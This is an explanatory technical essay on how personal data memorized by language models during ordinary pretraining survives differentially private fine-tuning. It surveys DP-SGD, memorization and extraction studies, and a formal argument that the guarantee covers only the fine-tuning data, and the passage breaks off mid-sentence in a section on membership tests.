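# How personal data memorized in pretraining can survive differentially private fine-tuning of language models

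## Language models, personal data and differential privacy

Differentially private fine-tuning adapts a language model to sensitive text while putting a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the result. A record is one piece of text about or from a person, such as an email, a patient note or a line of contact details. Developers usually start with a model that has already gone through pretraining, a much larger round of training on web text, normally without such a limit. Personal details in the web text can therefore enter the model before private fine-tuning begins.

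*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, on its users' chat messages. The company applies differential privacy (DP) at a very strict setting, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², and promises users that the model preserves privacy. A man, called Peter W. in the paper, types the opening of a sentence about his own phone number. The model completes the number correctly and adds his other contact details. When he complains, the company replies that its guarantee holds because it covers the chat messages, and that he lost his privacy years earlier when he put the details online himself.

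Tramèr and his co-authors invented the company, its chat messages and the complaint, but the memorization is real. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted a real person's name and full contact details from GPT-2 as OpenAI released it. That person gave them permission to use the example in redacted form. Tramèr and his co-authors assumed for the story that the details would survive a round of private fine-tuning.

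### How a language model holds text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole string is the product of these:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Differences in the probability of each token compound over a sequence. If a model gives each digit of a ten-digit phone number a probability of 0.9, it gives the whole number a probability of about 0.35. If it guesses at random, giving each digit a probability of 0.1, the whole number has a probability of one in ten billion. Memorization here means that a model gives a specific training text a much higher probability than it would have if trained without that text.

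The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which raises the probability of some training text. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a model would score best on this objective by memorizing which token follows every passage in its training set. Pretraining starts from random weights and produces the base model. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller dataset, changing the base weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ without first erasing Φ₀. It therefore starts with whatever probability the base model gave to a phone number, and only ΔΦ can change that probability.

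Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes substantial computing resources, so developers often use methods that train fewer parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the base weights, trains pairs of thin matrices, and adds each pair's product to the frozen weights. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) also freezes the base weights, but trains a short sequence of vectors that precedes the input like extra tokens. Last-layer training updates only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token.

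The number of parameters trained differs widely between methods. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) adapted Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They trained all one billion in full fine-tuning, 130 million parameters for prefix tuning, 100 million for the last layer and 1 million for LoRA. The prefix figure is much higher than the 0.1 per cent that Li and Liang report. Li and Liang run the prefix through a larger helper network during training and then discard the network, and the higher count may include such a network. LoRA and prefix tuning keep the base parameters unchanged in the finished system, alongside the added ones.

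### What differential privacy promises

DP is a property of a randomized procedure. The procedure M takes in a dataset and returns a result, in this case a set of trained weights. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used for neural networks, M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

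$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so it limits changes in both directions. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the bound on the ratio fails, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

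If we ignore δ, ε = 0.1 permits a ratio of about 1.105, so a result that had a 1 per cent chance without somebody's record can have at most about a 1.1 per cent chance with it. At ε = 8 the permitted ratio is nearly 3,000, and the same result could go from 1 per cent to near certainty without breaking the inequality. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, note that database queries typically use ε below 1 and that deep learning usually relaxes this to 10 or less. The invented company's setting is therefore much stricter than common practice. Because the result here is the weights themselves, the limit holds even against an attacker who can inspect every weight and knows how the training worked. The limit covers only M's input dataset, which for the company is the chat messages.

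The protection that differential privacy gives depends on what counts as one record, the unit of protection. In language modelling, this is commonly a single training example, a sequence of tokens. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) points out that people who contribute more sequences then get weaker protection. Suppose a user wrote fifty of the messages and the guarantee is ε = 0.1 per message. Each message removed multiplies the permitted ratio of output probabilities by e^0.1, so removing all fifty raises it to e⁵, or about 148. User-level DP avoids this by defining neighbours as datasets that differ in everything one user contributed, which requires training to limit each user's combined effect. Even that unit fits text imperfectly, because someone's phone number may appear in messages that three friends wrote, and removing the person's own messages leaves it there. Ponomareva and colleagues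 acknowledge that finding an appropriate unit for text is hard.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to train a network with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training picks a random batch of examples, computes how the weights should move to lower the average loss on them (the gradient), and moves the weights a little that way. DP-SGD takes the same step with more care:

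1. For each example xᵢ in the batch, compute a separate gradient gᵢ.
2. Clip it. If gᵢ is longer than a fixed norm C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by the batch size B, and move the weights against the result by an amount that the learning rate η sets.

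In symbols, with θ for the weights,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)$$

Abadi and colleagues write L, for "lot", where this formula has B. Ten years later, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the same step, apart from such differences in notation. Clipping limits every gradient to length at most C, so adding or removing one example can shift the sum by at most C, and noise on the scale of σC makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

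Each step still leaks a little information, and a bookkeeping method called the privacy accountant converts the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps into a final ε. For a training run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4, a 1 per cent sample at each step and δ = 10⁻⁵, the accountant in Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run. The calculation assumes truly random sampling, but Ponomareva and colleagues observe that developers commonly shuffle the data instead and still report the stronger guarantee calculated for random sampling.

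### Why pretraining came first

For several years DP-SGD produced poor models, and one suspected cause was the size of the networks. DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a version of GPT-2 with 125 million weights, that length is about 11,000 times σC, while the sum of the clipped gradients from a batch of 1,024 examples has length at most 1,024 times C. Results in image recognition were also discouraging. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a network that reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark with ordinary training; the best private result without extra data was 32.4 per cent, at ε = 8.

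In *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020) trained small networks without differential privacy (DP) on the Brown corpus, a public collection of English, and then fine-tuned them with DP on 10,000 Reddit comments that stood in for private data. DP training on the comments alone gave useless models. With pretraining, the smaller network reached a perplexity of 1,473 at ε = 9.75, a modest improvement on the 1,585 it scored without any fine-tuning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning scored 45, and the private models could not write a coherent sentence.

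Larger base models made differentially private fine-tuning practical. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 turn tables of restaurant facts into short descriptions, and compared the pretrained model with the same network started from random weights. They scored the output using BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions.

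| Starting weights | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 69.5 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Random | 65.7 | 24.2 | 15.5 |

Pretraining added about 4 points on this task without privacy and 39 points at ε = 8. Larger pretrained models also did better under DP than smaller ones, so the fear about network size proved largely unfounded for fine-tuning. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found the same pattern with methods that train few parameters. They trained less than 1 per cent of the parameters of RoBERTa-Large, a model for classifying text, and it averaged 90.3 per cent over four tasks at ε = 6.7, against 93.4 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

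These results made it standard to pretrain on public text without DP and then fine-tune on sensitive text with DP. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the "private" datasets in such experiments were mostly ordinary public text, close to what the base models had already seen, and that the gain may be smaller for text that has little in common with the web, such as medical records.

The researchers who established this recipe knew that differential privacy did not protect the data used in its first stage, pretraining. Li and colleagues warned that web text may contain personal information and urged developers to build more carefully selected public corpora. In a footnote, Yu and colleagues acknowledged the concern but set it aside, reasoning that the base models were already public and any loss of privacy had already happened. That argument is fair for a model anyone can download, but it is less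 convincing for someone like Peter W., whose details could now appear in a new product and reach people who would never have looked for them.

### Two ways of measuring leakage

Researchers test for leakage with membership inference and with extraction. In membership inference, the tester has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The simplest test classifies a record as training data if the model predicts it unusually well. This works badly on its own because models also give high probability to dull text, such as one phrase repeated many times. In one batch of GPT-2 output, Carlini and colleagues checked 100 candidates picked for low perplexity and found that 9 were memorized. When they picked candidates that GPT-2 predicted well but a standard file-compression program could not compress much, the number rose to 59. Better tests generally use a similar comparison,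 often with a second language model.

A common score for such tests is the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Because an average can hide a few badly exposed people, a second score measures the share of members the test identifies when it wrongly flags only a set share of non-members, such as 1 per cent. This score is called the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

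Extraction is a stricter test, because the tester has to get the model to output the memorized text. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of some prompt. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, used membership tests to narrow them down to 1,800 candidates, and confirmed 604 as training text with OpenAI's help. Of these, 46 named private individuals and 32 contained contact details. Three years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported extracting more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT with $200 of queries. These counts are minimums, since other prompts might have extracted more.

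Researchers also plant canaries, random strings inserted into the training data, so that their tests don't depend on happening to find a prompt that works. They rank the canary among all the strings it could have been by the probability the model assigns to each. The exposure score is log₂ of the number of possible strings minus log₂ of the canary's rank. Li and colleagues planted canaries with 100,000 possible values, for which the maximum exposure is about 17. After ordinary fine-tuning on data that contained a canary ten times, its exposure was at the maximum. After DP fine-tuning at ε = 3, it averaged 1.3.

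Those canaries were in the fine-tuning data, where DP was applied. Peter W.'s record was in the pretraining data, so a low canary score does not show whether the model leaks it. Marek and colleagues therefore propose separately auditing the pretraining data after fine-tuning, though their own benchmark, like most of this work, mainly measures leakage from the fine-tuning data.

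## How a base model memorizes one person's record

During pretraining, a model memorizes personal details, such as a phone number, through the same weight updates that teach it spelling and grammar. Whether the model retains the number depends on how often it recurs during training and on what the model trains on in between.

### From one exposure to a memorized number

Suppose Peter W.'s ten-digit phone number appears just after his name on a web page in the pretraining data. Before training on the page, the model can predict from the context that digits come next, but not which ones. It gives each possible digit a probability of about 0.1, so the full phone number has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰.

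Training on the page raises the probability of its tokens by changing their logits, the last-layer scores that the network converts into probabilities. If the correct digit has probability p, a small increase in its logit raises log p by 1 − p times that increase. The effect is strong while the model is guessing (0.9 at p = 0.1) and weak once it has learned the digit (0.02 at p = 0.98). If repeated exposures bring every digit to 0.98, the probability of the whole number is

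$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$$

Someone who enters the text that came before the number will then get the number about four times in five. If the other nine digits share the remaining 0.02 equally, the correct digit's logit is about 6.1 higher than each of theirs, because ln(0.98 ÷ 0.0022) ≈ 6.1. Real tokenizers often put several digits into one token, so the product has fewer factors, but the calculation works the same way.

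Most of what a model learns from a page also appears on other pages. It can learn from thousands of documents that "phone" often precedes digits, but it can learn the seventh digit of Peter's number only by memorizing it from documents that contain the number.

The probability of a record falls again between copies. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model. The log probability of a fact jumped right after the model trained on a batch containing it, then declined until the next exposure. A record therefore survives if copies arrive often enough to offset the decline, or if later updates happen not to lower its probability.

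Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found evidence of both routes in the Pythia models. For 128 texts, half of them memorized, they simulated training updates at checkpoints saved during pretraining. They measured how well each update aligned with the direction that would lower the loss on a given text. An alignment of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative value means that the update tends to raise the loss on the text. In Pythia-1B, the update from training on a text itself had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized texts that occurred more than five times in the corpus, about 0.25 for memorized texts that occurred up to five times, and about 0.18 for texts the model had not memorized. Updates from other training data had a negative alignment for the frequent memorized texts,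 which explains why those needed repetition, and an alignment close to zero for the rare ones.

Eichin and colleagues selected texts that the final model could recite, which excluded any rare records that had been overwritten. Their results therefore don't show that rare records are generally safe from overwriting. They also had to leave one part of the optimizer's update out of the simulation and estimate another, because the saved checkpoints lack that information.

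Memorization began within the first 1,000 steps, under 1 per cent of training, when the losses of the memorized texts separated from those of the other texts. The number of copies is not the only factor. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of how models acquire facts in pretraining, found that frequency by itself did not determine when a model learned or forgot a fact. It suggested that when the fact first appears and how the text refers to the person or thing may also matter.

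*Apertus* (2025) offers some support for this account. It describes open models trained with a loss that skips selected tokens, so training does not reinforce an unbroken string. The models reproduced no test passages from books, even after up to 128 exposures. This is weak evidence about a string as short as a phone number, however, because the main test used 500-token passages.

### What counts as memorized

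The most common test is verbatim completion. The tester gives the model the tokens that preceded a string in the training data, takes the most likely next token at every step (greedy decoding), and checks whether the output matches the string. Studies of Pythia often use a 32-token prompt and require the next 32 tokens to match exactly.

The test can miss a number that the model leaks often. Suppose nine of Peter's digits each have probability 0.98, but the tenth has 0.4 and a wrong digit in its place has 0.5. Greedy decoding then always gives the wrong number, although random sampling gives the right one about a third of the time. The result can also depend on hardware. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce the exact match for 10 to 20 per cent of the Pythia texts that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences. Verbatim completion can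 also count text as memorized when the model could have predicted it without having seen it in training.

Repeated sampling deals with the first of these problems. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey, describe a definition called (n, p)-discoverable extraction. If one sample contains the string with probability q, the chance that at least one of n samples contains it is

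$$1-(1-q)^n$$

and the string counts as memorized if this is at least p. At 0.82, Peter's number will almost certainly appear within three samples. If every digit had probability 0.4, the whole number would have about one chance in 9,500 per sample, and an attacker would need about 6,600 samples for an even chance of seeing it. The definition still depends on the prompt, and a large enough n would eventually produce any number by luck. An attacker who doesn't know the number also has to work out which of the sampled numbers is real.

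Canary exposure is log₂ of the number of possible strings minus log₂ of the planted string's rank, so its maximum for a ten-digit number is log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2. Because exposure depends only on rank, it can detect weak memorization, but a high score need not mean that the model will output the string. For example, if the model gave each correct digit a probability of 0.2 and split the rest equally among the other nine digits, the number would rank first out of ten billion and have maximum exposure, but the model would output it only about once in ten million samples. Exposure is also better suited to strings that researchers planted themselves than to most people's details, which entered the corpus without anyone recording the number of copies.

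The general definition of memorization requires comparing the model with one that was not trained on the record, and none of these measures does so directly. This comparison, called counterfactual memorization, distinguishes memorization from guessing but requires a second training run. Researchers reduce the computation by training a few models that each leave out a large subset of the data.

### Hubble's paired models

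*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) builds this comparison into a set of open models. Each model has a standard and a perturbed version, trained identically except for text inserted into the perturbed version's corpus. The eight main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The inserted text, which included book passages, benchmark questions, chats and biographies, made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

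One set of biographies described invented people, giving their names, nationalities, birthplaces, universities, occupations, birth dates, email addresses and long random identifiers. Another set came from European Court of Human Rights cases. The team removed 7,540 documents that already matched the insertions, then randomly chose how many times each text would appear, from 0 to 256. Randomizing the count separates the effect of repetition from other differences between popular and obscure texts on the real web.

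Membership tests on the invented biographies show how strongly the number of copies affects memorization. The scores below are AUCs for a test that uses only the model's loss, where 0.5 is chance level. Both models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

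A single copy was almost undetectable with this test. The best of the four tests the team tried reached only 0.571 for the 8B model. With 16 copies, the larger model was already much more exposed than the smaller one.

The number of copies matters relative to the size of the corpus. With the same number of copies, 8B models memorized less on nearly every task when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion. Sixteen copies is one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3, a commercial model family, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If relative frequency were all that mattered, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to 480 copies in 15 trillion. Few private people's details appear that often. But larger models memorize from fewer copies, so this calculation probably understates the risk for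 commercial models with many more than 8 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models to test how timing affects memorization. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, with the inserted text confined to one half or one quarter of the run. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained with the same text spread throughout the run. Across checkpoints, memorization scores rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then fell, even for texts with 256 copies. The researchers recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. They also stress that their tests set only a lower bound on memorization, and that later fine-tuning can sometimes bring pretraining data back.

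Attackers could recover more from a biography if they already knew more of it. When the prompt supplied most of the rest of the biography, 16 copies were enough for the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens to output a missing detail almost every time. The success rate was considerably lower when the prompt contained only the name.

Recall also depended on the kind of detail. Email addresses were the easiest to recover, and the model could reconstruct them with high accuracy from every type of prompt. The 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the correct address from 15 similar ones for 86 per cent of the highly duplicated biographies. Occupation was harder to recover. With only the name and nationality in the prompt, the models picked the right occupation less than half the time, while they identified most other details almost perfectly at high numbers of copies. The models could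 complete the random identifiers when given the whole preceding biography but not when given the name alone. The invented biographies contained no phone numbers, so Hubble supports the example of Peter's number only by analogy with the identifiers and email addresses.

### Personal data in real corpora

Experiments with inserted text show what causes memorization, but not how common it is for real people's data. In the first large demonstration, which used GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues showed that memorization does not require overfitting, the usual explanation for leakage. GPT-2's loss was only about 10 per cent lower on its training data than on new text, yet it had memorized some strings that occurred in a single document. OpenAI had gone through the 40-gigabyte corpus about 12 times, so the model was trained about 12 times even on a page that appeared once. Many later models are trained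 on most of their text only once, so copies across different pages matter more.

Most companies do not publish their pretraining data, so recent measurements rely on models whose corpora researchers can search. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, the 383-billion-token corpus used to train Pythia. They wrote pattern-matching rules, checked 1,750 of the matches by hand, and used the error rates to estimate that the corpus contains 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses, 4.4 million of IP addresses and about 307,000 of US and Canadian phone numbers. One person's address may account for many of these occurrences. The correction for errors was large for phone numbers because most of the matches were something else.

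Subramani and colleagues then gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each of 483 confirmed items. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7 per cent. Calculated from their percentages, the largest model completed 42 of 214 email addresses and 6 of 142 phone numbers. The share of email addresses completed rose steadily with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the share of phone numbers showed no clear trend. Area codes were about five times as likely to be correct as full numbers, which would be expected if a model can infer them from a nearby place name.

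Some of these completions may be guesses. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with the multilingual mGPT models in 32 languages. They measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt. Given the preceding text from the corpus, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained a matching stretch covering 90 per cent of each email address the model recovered and 50 per cent of each one it missed. For phone numbers, the figures were 85 and 18 per cent. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

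When Luo and colleagues counted only cases where the prompt contained less than half of the answer, recovery fell to nearly zero. They also found that the models' probabilities followed the same pattern for details from the training data and from held-out text, which is hard to explain if the models were relying mainly on memory.

This is a serious objection to the Pythia percentages, because Subramani and colleagues did not remove such clues from their prompts or compare the results with a model trained on other data. It doesn't explain Hubble's results, because the standard models provide that comparison. A model may also have memorized an address that resembles its owner's name, so a clue in the prompt doesn't rule out memorization. The two sets of findings are consistent if most personal details leave little trace in the model and a minority, mainly those with many copies in the training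 data, leave a strong one. The average risk over thousands of records would then look low even though a few people were badly exposed.

### Linking a detail to a name

A model may be able to complete a phone number on a particular web page but fail when asked for it by the owner's name. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, called the first ability memorization and the second association. They tested GPT-Neo, an open model family trained on the Pile, on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron Corpus, a public collection of the company's emails. They left out Enron addresses because these followed an obvious pattern.

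Given 200 tokens of original context, the largest model completed 8.80 per cent of the addresses. The plain prompt "the email address of [name] is" recovered 1 address out of 3,238. The most successful prompt without extra information copied the header of a forwarded email, with the name in its usual place, and recovered 1.24 per cent. That prompt recovered 0.19 per cent of an equal number of addresses absent from the training data, so guessing explains only part of the result. The gap between the plain prompt and the header prompt suggests that the models were continuing familiar text more than retrieving an address from a name.

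When Huang and colleagues gave the model the email domain and five example addresses from it, accuracy reached 37 per cent, but a simple rule for building addresses from names reached 47 per cent. They concluded that the risk of a targeted attack was low, and pointed out that anyone who already has the original context usually has the address as well. That argument is weaker when the text is private, or when a chatbot user happens to type similar text without looking for anybody.

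The weak link between names and details may be partly due to training on exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained another pair of Hubble models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. With nearly the whole biography in the prompt, the 8B model trained on paraphrases picked the missing detail 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the one trained on identical copies. With only the name in the prompt, however, the model trained on paraphrases did better when biographies appeared many times in training. A person's details may therefore be easier to look up if they appear in several different wordings than if they appear many times on copies of one page. There is still little evidence that such lookups work for phone numbers in real corpora. Luo and colleagues' name-based prompts recovered fewer than 0.01 per cent of the numbers.

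### Where the text sits in the network

*Guess or Recall?*, a 2025 study of memorization in language models, summarizes earlier work in which many different tokens in a passage could trigger its recall. That recall used parts of the network that also handle ordinary language, which suggests that a memorized paragraph has no single location. A small change might delete a phone number if it occupied a few known weights, but the evidence supports this only for changes that researchers target carefully.

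Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia learned memorized text most strongly in its lower layers, especially in the MLP blocks, which process each token position separately. They ranked the weights by how much each had helped the model learn the memorized texts. Setting the highest-ranked weights, well under a thousandth of the total, to zero stopped Pythia-1B from reciting the sampled texts and raised its loss on other text by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head, which carries information between token positions, could have the same effect. This may block the route by which the model recalls many texts without erasing each one. Eichin and colleagues also used the memorized texts to find the weights, and they did not establish what else the change damaged.

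Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, identified weight directions used for memorization without using particular memorized texts. They measured how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in different directions. The loss on one memorized text may curve sharply in some direction, but that direction differs from text to text, so the loss looks flat there when averaged over many texts. The average loss remains curved in directions that many texts use. The researchers removed the flat directions from MLP weights in three layers of the open model OLMo-2 7B. On pretraining passages that the model had recited almost perfectly, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent.

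The edit raised perplexity on general text from 19.0 to 22.8. Arithmetic scores fell to between 66 and 74 per cent of their original level, recall of facts without a reference text to between 74 and 86 per cent, and exact recitation of famous historical quotations to 16.1 per cent. Logical reasoning hardly changed.

Given these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a memorized record by accident. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature partly from the size of the gradients that typical text produces, so typical text moves the weights little in flat directions. Fine-tuning on similar text should therefore leave the weights mostly unchanged in those directions, which agrees with the near-zero alignment that Eichin and colleagues measured for rare memorized texts. This remains an inference, since neither team tested fine-tuning with differential privacy, which also adds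 random noise to every weight it trains. Hubble's early insertions did fade under ordinary training, but those models were pretrained on another 75 billion tokens before the final test, far more text than a company's chat messages would normally supply.

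## What the privacy guarantee on fine-tuning proves and what it leaves out

Differentially private fine-tuning starts from a base model and a dataset, and its guarantee covers only the dataset. To see why, write the whole training process as two functions. Let A be ordinary pretraining, which turns the pretraining data into a base model. Let F be DP fine-tuning, which takes that base model and the fine-tuning data and returns the finished model:

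$$M(D_{\text{pre}},D_{\text{ft}})=F\big(A(D_{\text{pre}}),\,D_{\text{ft}}\big)$$

Suppose the base model has some fixed weights w. The clipping and noise in DP-SGD do not depend on w, so the accountant returns the same ε for a network with random weights as for one that has memorized thousands of phone numbers. For every w, every pair of neighbouring fine-tuning datasets and every set S of possible finished models,

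$$\Pr[F(w,D_{\text{ft}})\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(w,D'_{\text{ft}})\in S]+\delta$$

Pretraining is also random, but the inequality holds for each base model that A could produce, so it still holds when we average over them. M is therefore (ε, δ)-DP in the fine-tuning data, whatever the pretraining data contains. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2023) use the existing term semi-DP for this property in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*. Semi-DP requires an algorithm to be DP in the private data for every possible public dataset, but allows it to violate the privacy of the public data. Lowy and colleagues assume that the public data raises no privacy concerns, but web text containing people's phone numbers does.

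The proof also requires that the fine-tuning data affect the result only through F. If a company tries five base models on its users' chat messages and keeps the best, the messages also affect the choice of model, which the privacy accounting leaves out. Similarly, *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning* (2023) selects public pretraining text that resembles the private data, so the selection step must satisfy DP as well. The paper states that its guarantees do not cover the public data.

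### Why nothing follows for the pretraining data

Peter W.'s number was on a web page, not in the chat messages. A guarantee for him would have to compare the finished model with one whose pretraining data lacked that page. The inequality above has the same base model on both sides, so it does not make this comparison.

Under the post-processing rule, further computation cannot weaken a DP guarantee. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves a general version. If a result depends on a dataset only through an earlier result, no test on the later result can tell neighbouring datasets apart better than the best test on the earlier one. For Peter's page, fine-tuning is post-processing of the base model. If pretraining had been DP with ε = 2, the finished model would have kept that guarantee for him. But ordinary pretraining has no finite ε, so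 there is no guarantee for the rule to preserve.

Full fine-tuning adds noise to the weights that encode the memorized number, but that noise guarantees privacy only if we know the largest difference it must hide. Clipping limits that difference to C per step for a chat message. Ordinary pretraining does not limit how far Peter's page can move the base weights, so he gets no such guarantee. The noise may still damage the number, but we would have to measure that.

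A simple counterexample shows that no cleverer proof could fill the gap. Imagine a pretraining algorithm that copies the ten digits of Peter's number into ten weights of the first layer, and sets those weights to −1 if his page is absent. Let F train only the last layer. Let S be the set of finished models whose ten weights spell his number. With the page in the pretraining data, the finished model is in S with probability 1, and without the page the probability is 0. DP for the pretraining data would require

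$$1\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta$$

which is false for every finite ε and every δ below 1. Meanwhile F can satisfy its own guarantee at ε = 0.1 or at ε = 0.0001, and Peter's number leaks with certainty either way.

LoRA and prefix tuning are close to this example because they also freeze the base weights, although real pretraining doesn't store a number so neatly. Anyone who receives the added parameters as a separate file can remove them and run the original base model.

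In the extreme case, a company skips fine-tuning and ships GPT-2 unchanged. The product doesn't depend on the chat messages at all, so it satisfies DP for them with ε = 0 and δ = 0, but it still completes Peter's number. Tramèr and colleagues point out a similar oddity in image recognition. OpenAI's CLIP model correctly classifies 96.2 per cent of the images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark without having trained on the benchmark's training set, so by definition it achieves that accuracy with perfect privacy for that set.

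### Three people, three guarantees

The guarantee protects only people whose records are in the fine-tuning data. Suppose Maria has never put her phone number online, but it appears in one message she sent through the company's chat service, and that message is in the fine-tuning data. At ε = 0.1, the probability of any outcome of the training, including a successful extraction of her number, is at most 1.105 times what it would have been if she had not sent the message, plus δ. Peter's number is only in the pretraining data, so the guarantee does not limit the probability that someone extracts it.

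Tom's number is in both datasets. Taking it out of the whole pipeline means removing one record from each. Leaving out δ, the two changes give

$$\begin{aligned}\Pr[M(D_{\text{pre}},D_{\text{ft}})\in S]&\le e^{\varepsilon_{\text{ft}}}\Pr[M(D_{\text{pre}},D'_{\text{ft}})\in S]\\&\le e^{\varepsilon_{\text{ft}}+\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}\Pr[M(D'_{\text{pre}},D'_{\text{ft}})\in S]\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the fine-tuning guarantee. The second uses the post-processing rule and a guarantee on pretraining, if there is one. This is an instance of composition, the rule that the ε values of successive private steps add up, as do their δ values. *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy* (2026) states that when one algorithm uses another's output, composition requires the later algorithm to be DP for every fixed value of that output. DP-SGD meets this condition because its guarantee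 holds for every base model.

If the developer had pretrained with ε = 2 and fine-tuned with ε = 1, Tom's total would be 3. An outcome with a 1 per cent chance without his records could then have at most about a 20 per cent chance with them. Kairouz and colleagues show that the sum cannot in general be lowered without letting δ rise a little. A developer who ran both stages through one accountant might prove a total somewhat below 3. With ordinary pretraining, ε_pre is infinite, so the total stays infinite even if the developer cuts the fine-tuning ε from 1 to 0.1.

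An infinite bound leaves open whether Tom's number will leak. Like Maria, he still gets the limited guarantee that including his chat message changes little. Suppose a model fine-tuned without his message would complete his number 82 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.1, applying the inequality to both the completion and its failure shows that the chance would stay between about 80 and 84 per cent if his message were included. The guarantee therefore limits how much his message can either increase or reduce the chance of a leak.

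Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, describe a similar case in which Ada and her son Byron both join a medical survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the result through her own answer and, because Byron inherited them, through his. DP limits the effect of each answer to ε, so changing Ada's genes could have an effect of up to 2ε. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that DP limits the causal effect of a data point, but not everything the output may reveal about the person. Tom's phone number also reaches the output by two routes, pretraining and fine-tuning, and DP limits only its effect through fine-tuning.

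### The limit on membership tests

A true DP guarantee also limits how well anyone can tell whether a record was in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a tester examines the finished weights and answers "member" whenever they fall in some set S. The chance of that answer is the true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data and the false positive rate (FPR) if it was not, so the definition of DP gives

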